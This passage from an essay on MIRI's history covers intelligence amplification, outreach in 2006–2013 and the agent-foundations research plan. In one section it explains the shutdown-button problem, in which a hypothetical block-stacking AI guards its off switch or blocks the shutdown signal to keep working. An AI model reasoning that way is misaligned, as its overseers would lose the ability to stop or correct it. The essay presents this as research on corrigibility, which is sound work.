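Muehlhauser doubted that Friendly AI needed an IQ of 200. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against people building the easier, dangerous kind of AI. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. Even so, his researchers needed a delay about as much as Wei Dai's geniuses did, because few forecasts at the time left 150 years and many left less than 50.

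His main worry was that a powerful technique would spread and speed up science and economic growth in general. He leaned, with regret, toward the view that Friendly AI was more likely in slower-growing worlds. Developers could avoid this problem by giving the technique only to safety researchers, but he thought keeping it secret looked "awfully hard". The one exception he could think of was a treatment with, say, a 10% chance of causing cancer, which people devoted to Friendly AI might accept but most AI researchers would not.

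### A child born in 2012

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilizes several eggs, reads the DNA of each embryo, and implants the one with the best predicted traits. Even if this had worked perfectly on the day Wei Dai published his post, the first children would have been born in 2012 and turned 25 in 2037. The median forecast in Müller and Bostrom's poll was 2040 to 2050, so the first amplified researchers would have had 3 to 13 years to work. This leaves no time for developing the method, and geneticists still had to find most of the relevant gene variants, which required very large studies.

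One reader of the 2011 post wrote that planning for these technologies did not look like a top priority yet. It would clearly be one in another 20 years, the reader added, but by then it might be too late for some of the work.

The same calculation is less favorable now. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, two years after the median expert's date for AGI in the spring 2026 poll and 25 years after the date that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now give for a superhuman AI researcher. Stronger methods would have to be developed first. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification ("HIA") might increase the danger from AI, one participant guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic amplification technically possible within 5 or 10 years. If that work began at the end of 2026, the first children might be born between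 2032 and 2037 and turn 25 between 2057 and 2062. Another participant expected that nobody would try larger changes until a first, lightly modified generation had grown up healthy, and put the wait at about 50 years but called that a wild guess.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the mathematician who wrote the essay, accepts much of this. He worked at MIRI for seven years and, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. He now promotes what he calls reprogenetics, the use of genetic and reproductive technology to let parents make choices about their future children's genes. In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon for this to help, he concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years.

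### How many IQ points?

Embryo selection can only choose among the embryos that one couple produces, which limits the gain. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in IQ from choosing among ten embryos is 1.54 times the standard deviation of *predicted* IQ among them.

If a genetic predictor accounts for 4% of the variation in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.04, or 3 points, across the whole population. Siblings have about half the genetic variance, so among one couple's embryos the standard deviation is 3 ÷ √2, or about 2.1 points. The highest of ten predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting that embryo gains 1.54 × 2.1, or a little over 3 points. This agrees with the average gain of 3 points from ten embryos that Karavani and colleagues estimated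 in 2019, as cited in *Genetic enhancement as a cause area*.

Better predictors would increase the gain. If the combined additive effects of separate genes account for half of the variation in IQ, and a predictor captured all of that half, the standard deviation among embryos would be 7.5 points and choosing the best of ten would gain about 11.5. Choosing the best of a hundred would gain only about 19, because each further embryo adds less than the one before. Shulman and Bostrom used this kind of arithmetic in their 2014 paper on embryo selection.

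A single round of selection therefore doesn't give ordinary families children as intelligent as von Neumann. If Wei Dai was right about how the risk of accidents rises and falls, gains of 3 to 11 points might even be the wrong size, because they would mostly add people who can help build a superintelligence but can't make it safe.

The plan therefore needs a stronger method. In 2009, Carl Shulman discussed "iterated embryo selection," in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from a selected embryo's stem cells, combine them, and select again. Repeating this would allow several generations of breeding in a laboratory before any child is born. Others propose editing many genes at once. Wei Dai estimated that cloning von Neumann would cost $10 million per clone and about $100 billion altogether, roughly what the Apollo program cost. Readers replied that nobody could yet clone a human being,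 that attempts would cause many miscarriages and early deaths, and that the clones might be much less able than von Neumann, whose ability came partly from luck.

By 2026, companies were selling embryo screening to parents who wanted to reduce their children's risk of disease, and the technology for selecting on intelligence is almost the same. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025) sets out a roadmap for large-scale heritable gene editing to improve "everything from diabetes risk to intelligence". But the strong methods, which Benson-Tilsen describes as adding 30 or 50 IQ points, do not exist yet. He thinks geneticists already know enough about the relevant genes to make a world-class intellect likely, and that most of the remaining work is in stem cell biology.

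A reader of the *FAQ* disputed that. The existing data describe small genetic differences among ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the effects still add up when one person has hundreds of favorable variants, or what side effects would appear over a lifetime. Benson-Tilsen himself expects safety to limit how far anyone should push a trait. This disagreement affects the timing of the gain as well as its size. If doctors have to watch the first children grow up before they go further, the guess of 50 years looks reasonable.

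### Adults would not have to grow up

Amplifying adults' intelligence would remove the 20-year wait. The candidate methods are brain implants, drugs, gene editing in the adult brain, and stem cell transplants. Benson-Tilsen is enthusiastic about research on them but doubts they would be ready sooner. Genetic studies can draw on the natural variation among billions of living people, whereas a researcher who tries a new treatment on an adult volunteer waits perhaps a year for one data point, which practice on intelligence tests may have spoiled. Animal trials can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a human smarter. The adult brain has also lost much of a child's flexibility, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to reach. With implants, each tenfold increase in electrodes might take years, and strong amplification might need several such increases.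 Benson-Tilsen expects the whole effort to take decades.

He makes an exception for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he says he would probably leave his own work to join. This exception matters more than he allows, because money can shorten the adult route somewhat by funding many experiments at once, while the genetic route still has to wait for children to grow up. For anyone who expects AGI within 15 years, an adult method with no clear path to success is still a better bet than a genetic method that cannot be ready in time.

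### Why so few people took it up

This plan had hardly started, so shorter forecasts were not what ended it. Wei Dai recalls that he stopped pressing the argument after 2011 because he didn't think he was the right person to make it and Justin Shovelain seemed to be making progress with it. He suspects Yudkowsky's determination to build Friendly AI directly had something to do with the idea's disappearance, but admits he has no direct evidence. Yudkowsky had considered intelligence amplification and rejected it, though in mild terms.

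Another participant in that discussion recalled suggesting that amplification needed talent and funding, only to be told that MIRI was surely working on it already. A third blamed the subject itself, which makes grandmothers "gasp and frown". The history of eugenics gives people good reason to be wary, and one reader of the *FAQ* thought the new movement, like the old one, was promising too much on weak science. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenicists wanted the authorities to decide which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to choose.

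Yudkowsky has since changed his mind. According to Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he now suggests human intelligence amplification as a main way out, or *the* main way out, provided that something delays AGI first.

### More geniuses on both sides

The most damaging objection came from a commenter under Wei Dai's 2025 essay, who described the comment as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. The commenter pointed out that most existing geniuses don't work on safe AI, and that they have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. The obvious guess is that more geniuses would speed up all research equally, so the world would end up in the same place sooner.

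The commenter then suggested possible replies, including that there may be a dangerous middle range in which people are smart enough to advance AI but not to see why they shouldn't, and that amplification would lift people past it. Benson-Tilsen believes something like this. He thinks smarter AI researchers would grasp the danger more vividly, as someone used to exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He adds that today's researchers would struggle to keep up their morale if many obviously smarter people told them to stop.

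The behavior of people alive today gives this idea little support. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people (later revised to 7.5 million) had an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were trying to do anything about the danger from AI. Ten years ago they might never have thought about it, but that no longer explains their inaction. People with an IQ of 200 might act differently, but there are none to observe, and a plan shouldn't depend on that possibility.

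Another hope is that the gains would come from executives and politicians making better decisions. This would take tens of millions of amplified people, far more than anyone could produce before AGI. The commenter also noted that millions of people who are not in charge are already smarter than the current heads of governments and AI companies.

The commenter had more sympathy for selecting embryos on character as well as intelligence. But the science for this doesn't exist yet, and if it did, parents would have no special reason to prefer truth-seeking children who worry about AI over children who would grow up to run AI companies. The effect would also likely be small. *Genetic enhancement as a cause area* estimates that selecting from ten embryos, using a predictor that accounts for 4% of the variation in psychopathy, would lower the average score by about a fifth of a standard deviation.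 That might be worth having for other reasons, but it would barely change which careers a generation of highly intelligent people chose. Increasing the intelligence of only people with good character would work better, but Benson-Tilsen rules this out as largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

He has two more general replies. The first borrows a test from Bostrom. Almost nobody thinks that making people *less* intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be odd if the present level happened to be the best possible, so more intelligence probably helps. The second is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. More intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps destruction.

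Benson-Tilsen then wrote the best argument against his own case. Laws and customs have more or less adapted to people as they are, so the present level of intelligence may be better than it looks, and a sudden supply of geniuses could move faster than regulators can respond. Work on making AI more capable also absorbs talent easily, because thousands of people can run experiments in parallel and combine what works, and the pay is excellent. He thinks safety theory is mostly serial work with little feedback, and that it requires patience and humility as well as a high IQ. Moderately clever people therefore speed up capabilities research a good deal but hardly help with safety theory. He compares raising IQ without wisdom to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult. He doesn't believe all of these arguments, but says some of them give him real pause.

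I don't think this defeats Wei Dai's original argument, which included delaying AI. If ordinary people can't make a superintelligence safe, a world without amplification will fail whenever it builds one. Amplification, even if it speeds everything up, at least produces some people who might succeed. But those people need to grow up and work for some years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Without a delay, amplification mostly increases the number of people who could build one.

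### Slow plans without faith in slow AI

Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project tries to speed up reprogenetics by publishing research and holding an annual summit of scientists. Money has been scarce. On the funding page for *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he reported that he had raised nothing and was living on his savings. Some institutions are now interested, and *SFF's HSEE grant round* invites proposals on reprogenetics and brain interfaces, among other subjects. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* acknowledges that intelligence amplification may take longer than AGI.

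People who work on such plans need not believe that AI is far off. One participant in the discussion under Wei Dai's essay works almost entirely on projects that will take several decades to pay off, and remarked that this looks like great confidence in long timelines but isn't. The *FAQ* explains the reasoning with a simple model. Suppose that in every year without AGI there is the same chance, *h*, that it arrives in the next one, and that amplification would make the world safe after 50 years. Bringing that date forward to year 40 saves the world in every case where AGI would have arrived in between, which has a probability of

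(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50.

If *h* is 5%, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 14 years, and the ten-year improvement still reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. If *h* is 10%, AGI reaches a 50% chance in less than 7 years, and the reduction is about 1 point. The 10% case is not absurdly generous to slow plans, since it leaves about an 8% chance that AGI arrives after 2050, slightly less than Kokotajlo did.

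The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are too favourable to the plan. The calculation assumes that amplification is certain to work once it arrives, and a small organisation is unlikely to bring the technology forward by ten years. Bringing it forward by one year would be worth roughly a tenth of a point in the second case. If the commenter's objection is correct, part of the effect would also work against the plan, because the same children might bring AGI closer.

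Benson-Tilsen's stronger argument is that the work is neglected. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation, or the third on speeding up human intelligence amplification. If donors each conclude that AGI is probably near, they will all fund fast projects and may together leave slow ones with almost nothing, even if each donor gives long timelines some weight. That could justify a few more people and a modest budget for amplification, even if no one is sure when AGI will arrive.

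He also thinks nobody should assign more than about an 80% probability to AGI within 15 years. In his view, current systems get most of their abilities from human examples, and using AI to write code won't do much to speed up the most important research. The claim about coding looks much weaker now, given METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress.

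## What were outreach and community building meant to achieve?

Producing geniuses takes a generation, but many very able people were already alive in the 2000s, and hardly any of them had heard that advanced AI might be dangerous. From about 2006 to 2012, the Singularity Institute worked mainly on reaching them. Its staff hoped to persuade them, teach them to reason better, and let them recruit others, so that there would be many researchers by the time the problem became urgent.

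Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Institute's staff for GiveWell and took notes on this plan. They listed "evangelism" among their activities, by which they meant getting more people interested so that they could assemble a team to build Friendly AI later. The Institute spent about $500,000 a year and took in $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff had no immediate plans for extra money. They thought a real attempt to build Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the right team.

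### A conference, a forum and training camps

The Singularity Institute's best-known event was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and similar subjects. According to the Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Summit drew about 1,000 people and was beginning to make a profit. Speakers included Ray Kurzweil and Douglas Hofstadter, and a few, such as the philosopher David Chalmers, later did work that the Institute considered important to its mission.

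The web forum LessWrong grew out of a long series of essays by Yudkowsky about human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. By 2011 it had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and readers had started local groups in over 25 cities. That year the Institute also ran two rationality courses, called a "minicamp" and a "boot camp". It wanted a separate organisation to take over this teaching, and that organisation became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

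Much of this work had little obvious connection to AI. The Institute reasoned that advanced AI is an unusually hard problem, that probability theory and the psychology of error help with hard problems, and that "a larger community of critical thinkers" would supply recruits and donors. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, even wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on topics such as nutrition, partly to demonstrate that some people are better than others at working out what is true.

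The plan also called for staff to visit universities, programming contests and mathematics olympiads to look for researchers. If donations rose by $500,000, they would run a two-week summer programme for olympiad-level students, who would study decision theory and try their own research.

In January 2024 MIRI said its main focus in these years was building communities and fields concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving. MIRI's *2013 in Review* also says that most of the organisation's efforts went into outreach from 2006 until early 2013. A fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025) instead gives technical research as the main focus from 2000 to about 2022. The 2013 review is more believable, since its author was running the organisation at the time and had no reason to play down the research.

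### Why the plan needs decades

Outreach of this kind takes years to produce results. A student who discovered LessWrong in 2010 might need most of a decade to become a useful researcher and bring in students of their own, and the plan relied on this process repeating.

Suppose a field of ten researchers grows by 20% a year. It will have about 25 researchers after five years and about 950 after 25 years. Over the full 25 years, the field does about 4,700 person-years of work, 60% of it in the last five years. If AGI arrives in year 20 instead of year 25, the field loses that 60%.

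A growth rate of 20% a year is realistic. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical AI safety researchers grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, reaching roughly 600. Another 500 people worked on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical subjects, with estimated growth of about 30% a year. The 30% is only a loose average because it comes from a straight-line fit, which assumes that the field adds the same number of people every year and so grows by a smaller percentage each time.

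The headcounts are also rough. They cover organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many academics who do similar work under other names, and they include some people who work on other things. The analysis lists 25 people at one institute, where a reader employed there thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. But these errors probably distort the field's estimated size more than its growth rate.

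At 21% growth a year, the 600 technical researchers of 2025 would become fewer than 900 by 2027, the year for which Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in their November 2026 update. By 2050, the median expert's date for AGI in the spring 2026 poll, there would be about 70,000. No field is likely to grow that fast for so long, but even much slower growth would produce far more researchers by 2050 than by 2027.

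The field's growth can also speed up, and the events that shorten forecasts may contribute to this. Non-technical work began growing faster around 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The same analyst counted about 400 people in both parts of the field in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. That would mean growth of 40% a year, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough count. Even at that rate, the field takes two years to double, and newcomers still have to learn the subject.

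### MIRI cuts its outreach

In April 2013, shortly after changing its name, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It said that nobody could be sure more outreach would achieve much, and that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were taking up the subject with the backing of universities whose prestige MIRI could not match. CFAR had already taken over the rationality training, and Singularity University, an educational company co-founded by Kurzweil, had acquired the Summit.

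Shorter forecasts were not among MIRI's reasons for moving from movement-building to research in 2013. Müller and Bostrom's poll, taken at about this time, still implied several decades in which MIRI's efforts could compound. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, told supporters that a move into research had been the goal "for roughly a decade". Looking back on the year, he wrote that MIRI had judged it had done enough movement-building to make research its main work. In its own history, MIRI dates its leaders' growing concern about near-term AI to 2017, four years after the decision.

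MIRI's mathematical work was partly a way to recruit people, and it served that purpose better than strategy research. Mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without accepting the disputed assumptions about minds, values and the future of AI that academics needed to accept to take an interest in MIRI's strategy work. MIRI was delighted when Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one of its results within hours. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant argued that technical work attracted the most intelligent people more easily than strategy research did.

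The cuts continued the following year, when MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most outreach to Oxford, Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and others. In one sense the outreach plan had worked, since people with more prestige were now doing the same job and MIRI could stop.

### Money first, researchers later

Outreach brought in money sooner than it brought in researchers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008. Tallinn later described meeting him at a café in California in March 2009. After four hours, he was convinced that the argument that AI would lead to a bad outcome by default deserved to be taken seriously. According to Karnofsky's notes, Tallinn then spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone who could refute it, found nobody, and became a donor.

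Tallinn later co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, two of the organisations that took over MIRI's outreach. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances, promised to match the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised. One reader of Yudkowsky's essays thus helped pay for much of the field, though nobody planning outreach could count on finding such a reader.

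The number of researchers grew much more slowly. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, only one of whom, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. It received 227 serious applications to its workshops in about half a year and considered 60 of the applicants promising. The 35 researchers who attended workshops that year were nearly all under 30 and had published little, and Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people. The attendees' inexperience was a predictable result of recruiting through a web forum and student contests. It would matter less if AGI were 30 years away, because a 25-year-old would have time to become an expert.

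Nate Soares used MIRI's list of recommended courses to improve his mathematics quickly enough to attend a workshop in 2013. He later ran MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The community itself may be the clearest success. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* mentions that Metz, a journalist writing a book about AI, was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a group of people alert to the dangers of AGI and had succeeded.

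Ord makes the best case for slow projects of this kind in his essay for Forethought, using examples mostly from outside MIRI. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a phrase Ord did not understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. On Google Scholar alone, the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Ord also nearly decided against writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He finished it, and people who work on the biggest risks now tell him the book inspired them to start.

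His third example is not about AI but shows the compounding most clearly. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone.

Ord's examples are his own projects and those of people he knows, chosen after they had succeeded. They leave out fields that failed to form and books that changed no one's career, so they don't show how likely a new attempt is to succeed. They do show that people who went ahead despite fearing that time was short were sometimes right to do so, since a ten-year project that started in 2016 has finished before AGI, even if AGI arrives in 2027.

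### Did the publicity help to start the race?

News about superintelligence also reached people who wanted to build it. By one account, Shane Legg got the idea of AGI from a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind ten years later, and Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce its founders to their first funder. That funder, Thiel, was also the Singularity Institute's biggest donor.

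Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduces a tweet in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind to get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was in a position to know why OpenAI was started, but he may also have been needling Yudkowsky, who had been attacking companies like his for endangering everyone.

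The talk in 2000 is a weak example, because Yudkowsky was still trying to speed up AI then rather than warn about it. The commenter who doubted that more geniuses would help points this out, and also doubts that the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI motivated DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, probably never expected the Institute to build anything powerful, and DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

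However, the same commenter thinks there is, at least at first glance, a strong case that the *publicity* brought AGI closer. He weighs this against the help it gave the safety field, and leans toward telling people anyway, because he thinks people whose lives are at risk should normally hear about it.

The introduction to Thiel is harder to dismiss than the talk, because it helped DeepMind get money when few investors would have considered the company. How much time it saved is still unclear. DeepMind might have found another backer within a year or two, and the rapid progress of the 2010s also depended on faster chips and on research by people who had never read LessWrong. Some people who accept that the safety community helped start these companies think this was fortunate, because AGI might otherwise have come from firms with no interest in the danger.

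The Institute guarded against only some ways of speeding up AI. When Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that it prove its competence by producing commercially useful software, the staff replied that publishing anything of general use for building AGI could be dangerous. A person who can build AGI surely gives a company more than most published papers do, yet in the same interview the staff cited as a sign of outside approval that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another.

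The community also supplied some of the laboratories' methods. Paul Christiano, who worked with MIRI on mathematical logic in 2012 and 2013, later helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback at OpenAI. He meant it as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. *What just happened?*, a critical history of this period, argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to use the idea of "alignment research" to advance capabilities. Its author admits to once voting down an early post on this subject, probably for fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. Outreach had created a network in which the laboratories' critics were often friends or colleagues of the people who worked there, and this may have made some criticism harder to voice.

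It seems likely that outreach brought AGI somewhat closer, but Altman's claim that it did more for the race than anyone else seems much less likely to be true. Bringing AGI closer gives the safety field less time to grow. Even if outreach brought AGI forward by only two years, a field growing at 20% a year would be about 30% smaller when AGI arrived than it would have been without outreach.

### Outreach on a shorter schedule

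In 2023 MIRI returned to outreach, this time partly because forecasts had shortened. MIRI wrote in January 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. The public was also more receptive than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

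MIRI's earlier outreach mostly addressed potential technical researchers. Its new effort targets governments and the public that influences them, with the stated objective of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (MIRI 2024). In 2025 this work centred on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. Policymakers already have the power to act and don't need a doctorate in AI safety first, so a campaign aimed at them could in principle succeed within a year or two.

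MIRI's Lisa Thiergart, who had spoken at the 2023 emulation workshop, added a note to the 2024 announcement dissenting from the change. She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. She saw a greater need for solid technical evidence for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies than for philosophical arguments addressed to the public. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her approach and MIRI's both address people who are already in a position to act, as short timelines require, but they differ on which people to address and how to persuade them.

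Some outreach can produce results within months, such as briefing officials or hiring an experienced engineer from another specialty to work on AI safety. Ord lists founding a field, building a movement, training students and completing a doctorate among the activities that usually achieve less than quicker ones over three years. Anyone confident that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 should drop nearly all of these slower activities, unless they expect AI development to halt.

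Few people should be that confident, and Ord thinks those who work on AI risk now neglect slow projects, such as writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher and wait for people to read it. After *The Precipice*, he assumed there was no time for a second one. But he gives only about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of its value without that deadline. If the chance were three in five, it would keep 40%, and a very good book might still be worth writing.

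## Why did the Singularity Institute plan to solve the theory and build the AI itself?

The Singularity Institute wanted recruits because it meant to solve a problem that hardly anyone else was working on. Its idea of the problem and its plan both changed several times.

When Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, they wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, partly because they feared nanotechnology. According to MIRI's own history, they also assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. On that assumption, any superintelligence would be good, so there was no theory to finish first. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make an AI friendly and concluded that he had been completely wrong. MIRI dates its change of direction to about 2003, although he had written *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about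 MIRI strategy*, the transcript of an October 2013 meeting, he recalls inventing a theory, seeing how it would fail, and starting again about ten times before he arrived at *Creating Friendly AI*, which by 2013 he also considered "crap".

The new plan was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. Yudkowsky told the meeting that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it".

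Yudkowsky thought the theory had to come first because he expected the AI to rewrite itself, and any rewrite could permanently damage its goals. If each rewrite had an independent one in a thousand chance of doing so, the goals would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of surviving a thousand rewrites. He doubted that testing could ever make this risk small enough. He wanted something close to mathematical proof at the core, where the AI changes itself, but accepted ordinary statistical methods in many other parts.

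He also thought an AI's damaged goals were harder to repair than its damaged beliefs. If an AI came to believe that things fall upward, its predictions would soon fail and expose the error, but no observation would show it that it had started to value the wrong thing.

### The mathematics of reliable agents

From 2013, when it cut its outreach, MIRI concentrated on this theory, which it called "agent foundations". Textbook models of a rational agent place it outside the world it reasons about, much as a chess player sits outside the board. A real AI is a program running on a computer inside that world. It is much smaller than the world, it may have to reason about itself, and somebody, perhaps the AI itself, can alter it. MIRI wanted to know how such an agent should make decisions, how it could model a world too big to fit in its memory, how it could trust a successor it had built, and how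 to stop parts of it from pursuing goals of their own.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He compared it to infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now learn to handle. MIRI did not expect the answers to be a blueprint, but *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* argues for starting early because some theory already within reach would make safe systems easier to design later.

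One problem Yudkowsky put to the 2013 meeting, the shutdown button, was how to design an agent that pursues its goal competently and still lets people turn it off. For example, an AI might have the single goal of stacking red blocks as high as possible. It expects to stack ten blocks if nobody interferes and four if someone presses its off switch, and it estimates the probability of a press at *p*. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to stack 10 − 6*p* blocks. If guarding the switch takes the time needed to stack one block, it can expect to stack nine. It will therefore guard the switch whenever *p* is above one in six, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

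Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, first suggested a machine that halts whenever a certain input changes from zero to one. Yudkowsky replied that this was a fact about the machine, not the agent running on it, which would build a new machine without the switch as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that stacks as many blocks as it can while always obeying the rule that it halts on the signal. But that agent could obey the rule and still put a hand in front of the button so that the signal never came. A full solution would also have to protect the button from stray lasers while keeping it accessible to the programmers.

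Steinhardt thought it was too early to work on this hard version because several other problems had to be solved first. One was that nobody could describe precisely how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent and its own off switch. These dependencies made the research largely serial. A second team could not usefully start on the shutdown button while the first was still working out how to describe an agent inside its world.

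The research was also hard to delegate. Yudkowsky estimated that he had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before he could state it clearly enough for outsiders to finish. Soares wrote in 2018 that the only way MIRI had previously known to speed up its research was to add "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician".

This affected which problems MIRI studied. One of them, the Löbian obstacle, concerns an AI that acts only when it can prove an action safe and wants to build a successor with the same policy. To approve the successor, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both use the same axioms, it must prove this about its own proofs too. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only where it can already prove *P*. The AI can then trust only successors with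 weaker axioms than its own, so the axioms weaken with each generation.

Yudkowsky said at the meeting that he didn't consider this problem a big obstacle to AI and that it might never come up in a working design. He valued it because it was clear enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say so several times and had still assumed that MIRI thought the problem was important. Choosing problems for their clarity was a reasonable way to start a new field, but it meant that progress on MIRI's problems was not necessarily progress toward a safe AI.

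### An argument in October 2013

Karnofsky had called the meeting because he and two friends, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (then a biophysicist at Stanford), kept complaining to each other about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI.

Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would need to have cared about safety from the start, far more than any existing project did. He said they didn't have to work at MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was later called, but he was gathering people to do the research themselves rather than to influence others. Muehlhauser acknowledged that it was reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could finish before the rest of the world built AGI.

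Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a team Yudkowsky had personally trained, and that it needed a large academic field, like string theory. He pointed out that governments had sometimes taken control of dangerous technologies until people were ready for them. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't picture a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. He expected about 90% of the work on Friendly AI to be building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing that work would help careless developers too.

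Nobody at the meeting argued that AGI was close. Yudkowsky spoke of 30 years more than once, and Amodei guessed that Google might match human vision within 10 or 20. The dispute about timing was over whether to work on the deep philosophical problems before better AI existed. Karnofsky wanted to wait until researchers had better AI to help them and a real system to experiment on, instead of working in "our current laboratory of pure theory". MIRI later published a summary of the disagreements, approved by all the participants, in which Yudkowsky replies that by the time the tools are much better there may be no time left to use them, and that AI capable of helping with these problems may not be safe either. Karnofsky's advice depends on a long enough interval between useful AI and dangerous AI, whenever AGI arrives.

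The participants were also imagining different kinds of AI. Steinhardt doubted that logical methods would scale to human-level AI and thought statistical methods could be made robust. Amodei was skeptical that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained modules nobody could understand. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

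Steinhardt was right about that, and it matters more to the theory's fate than any forecast of dates. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and theorems about agents that prove things about their own code don't readily apply to them. Yudkowsky correctly predicted that developers would look for whatever performed best and try to understand it afterwards.

Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, guessed that Friendly AI would take 50 to 150 years, which was longer than most forecasts for the arrival of AI. MIRI was therefore relying on the problem being easier than he thought, or on AI arriving later than most experts expected.

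### The 2017 update

MIRI began to hedge before its forecasts changed. In August 2016, it announced that it would split its time between agent foundations and a new agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on making advanced machine-learning systems safe (MIRI, 2016).

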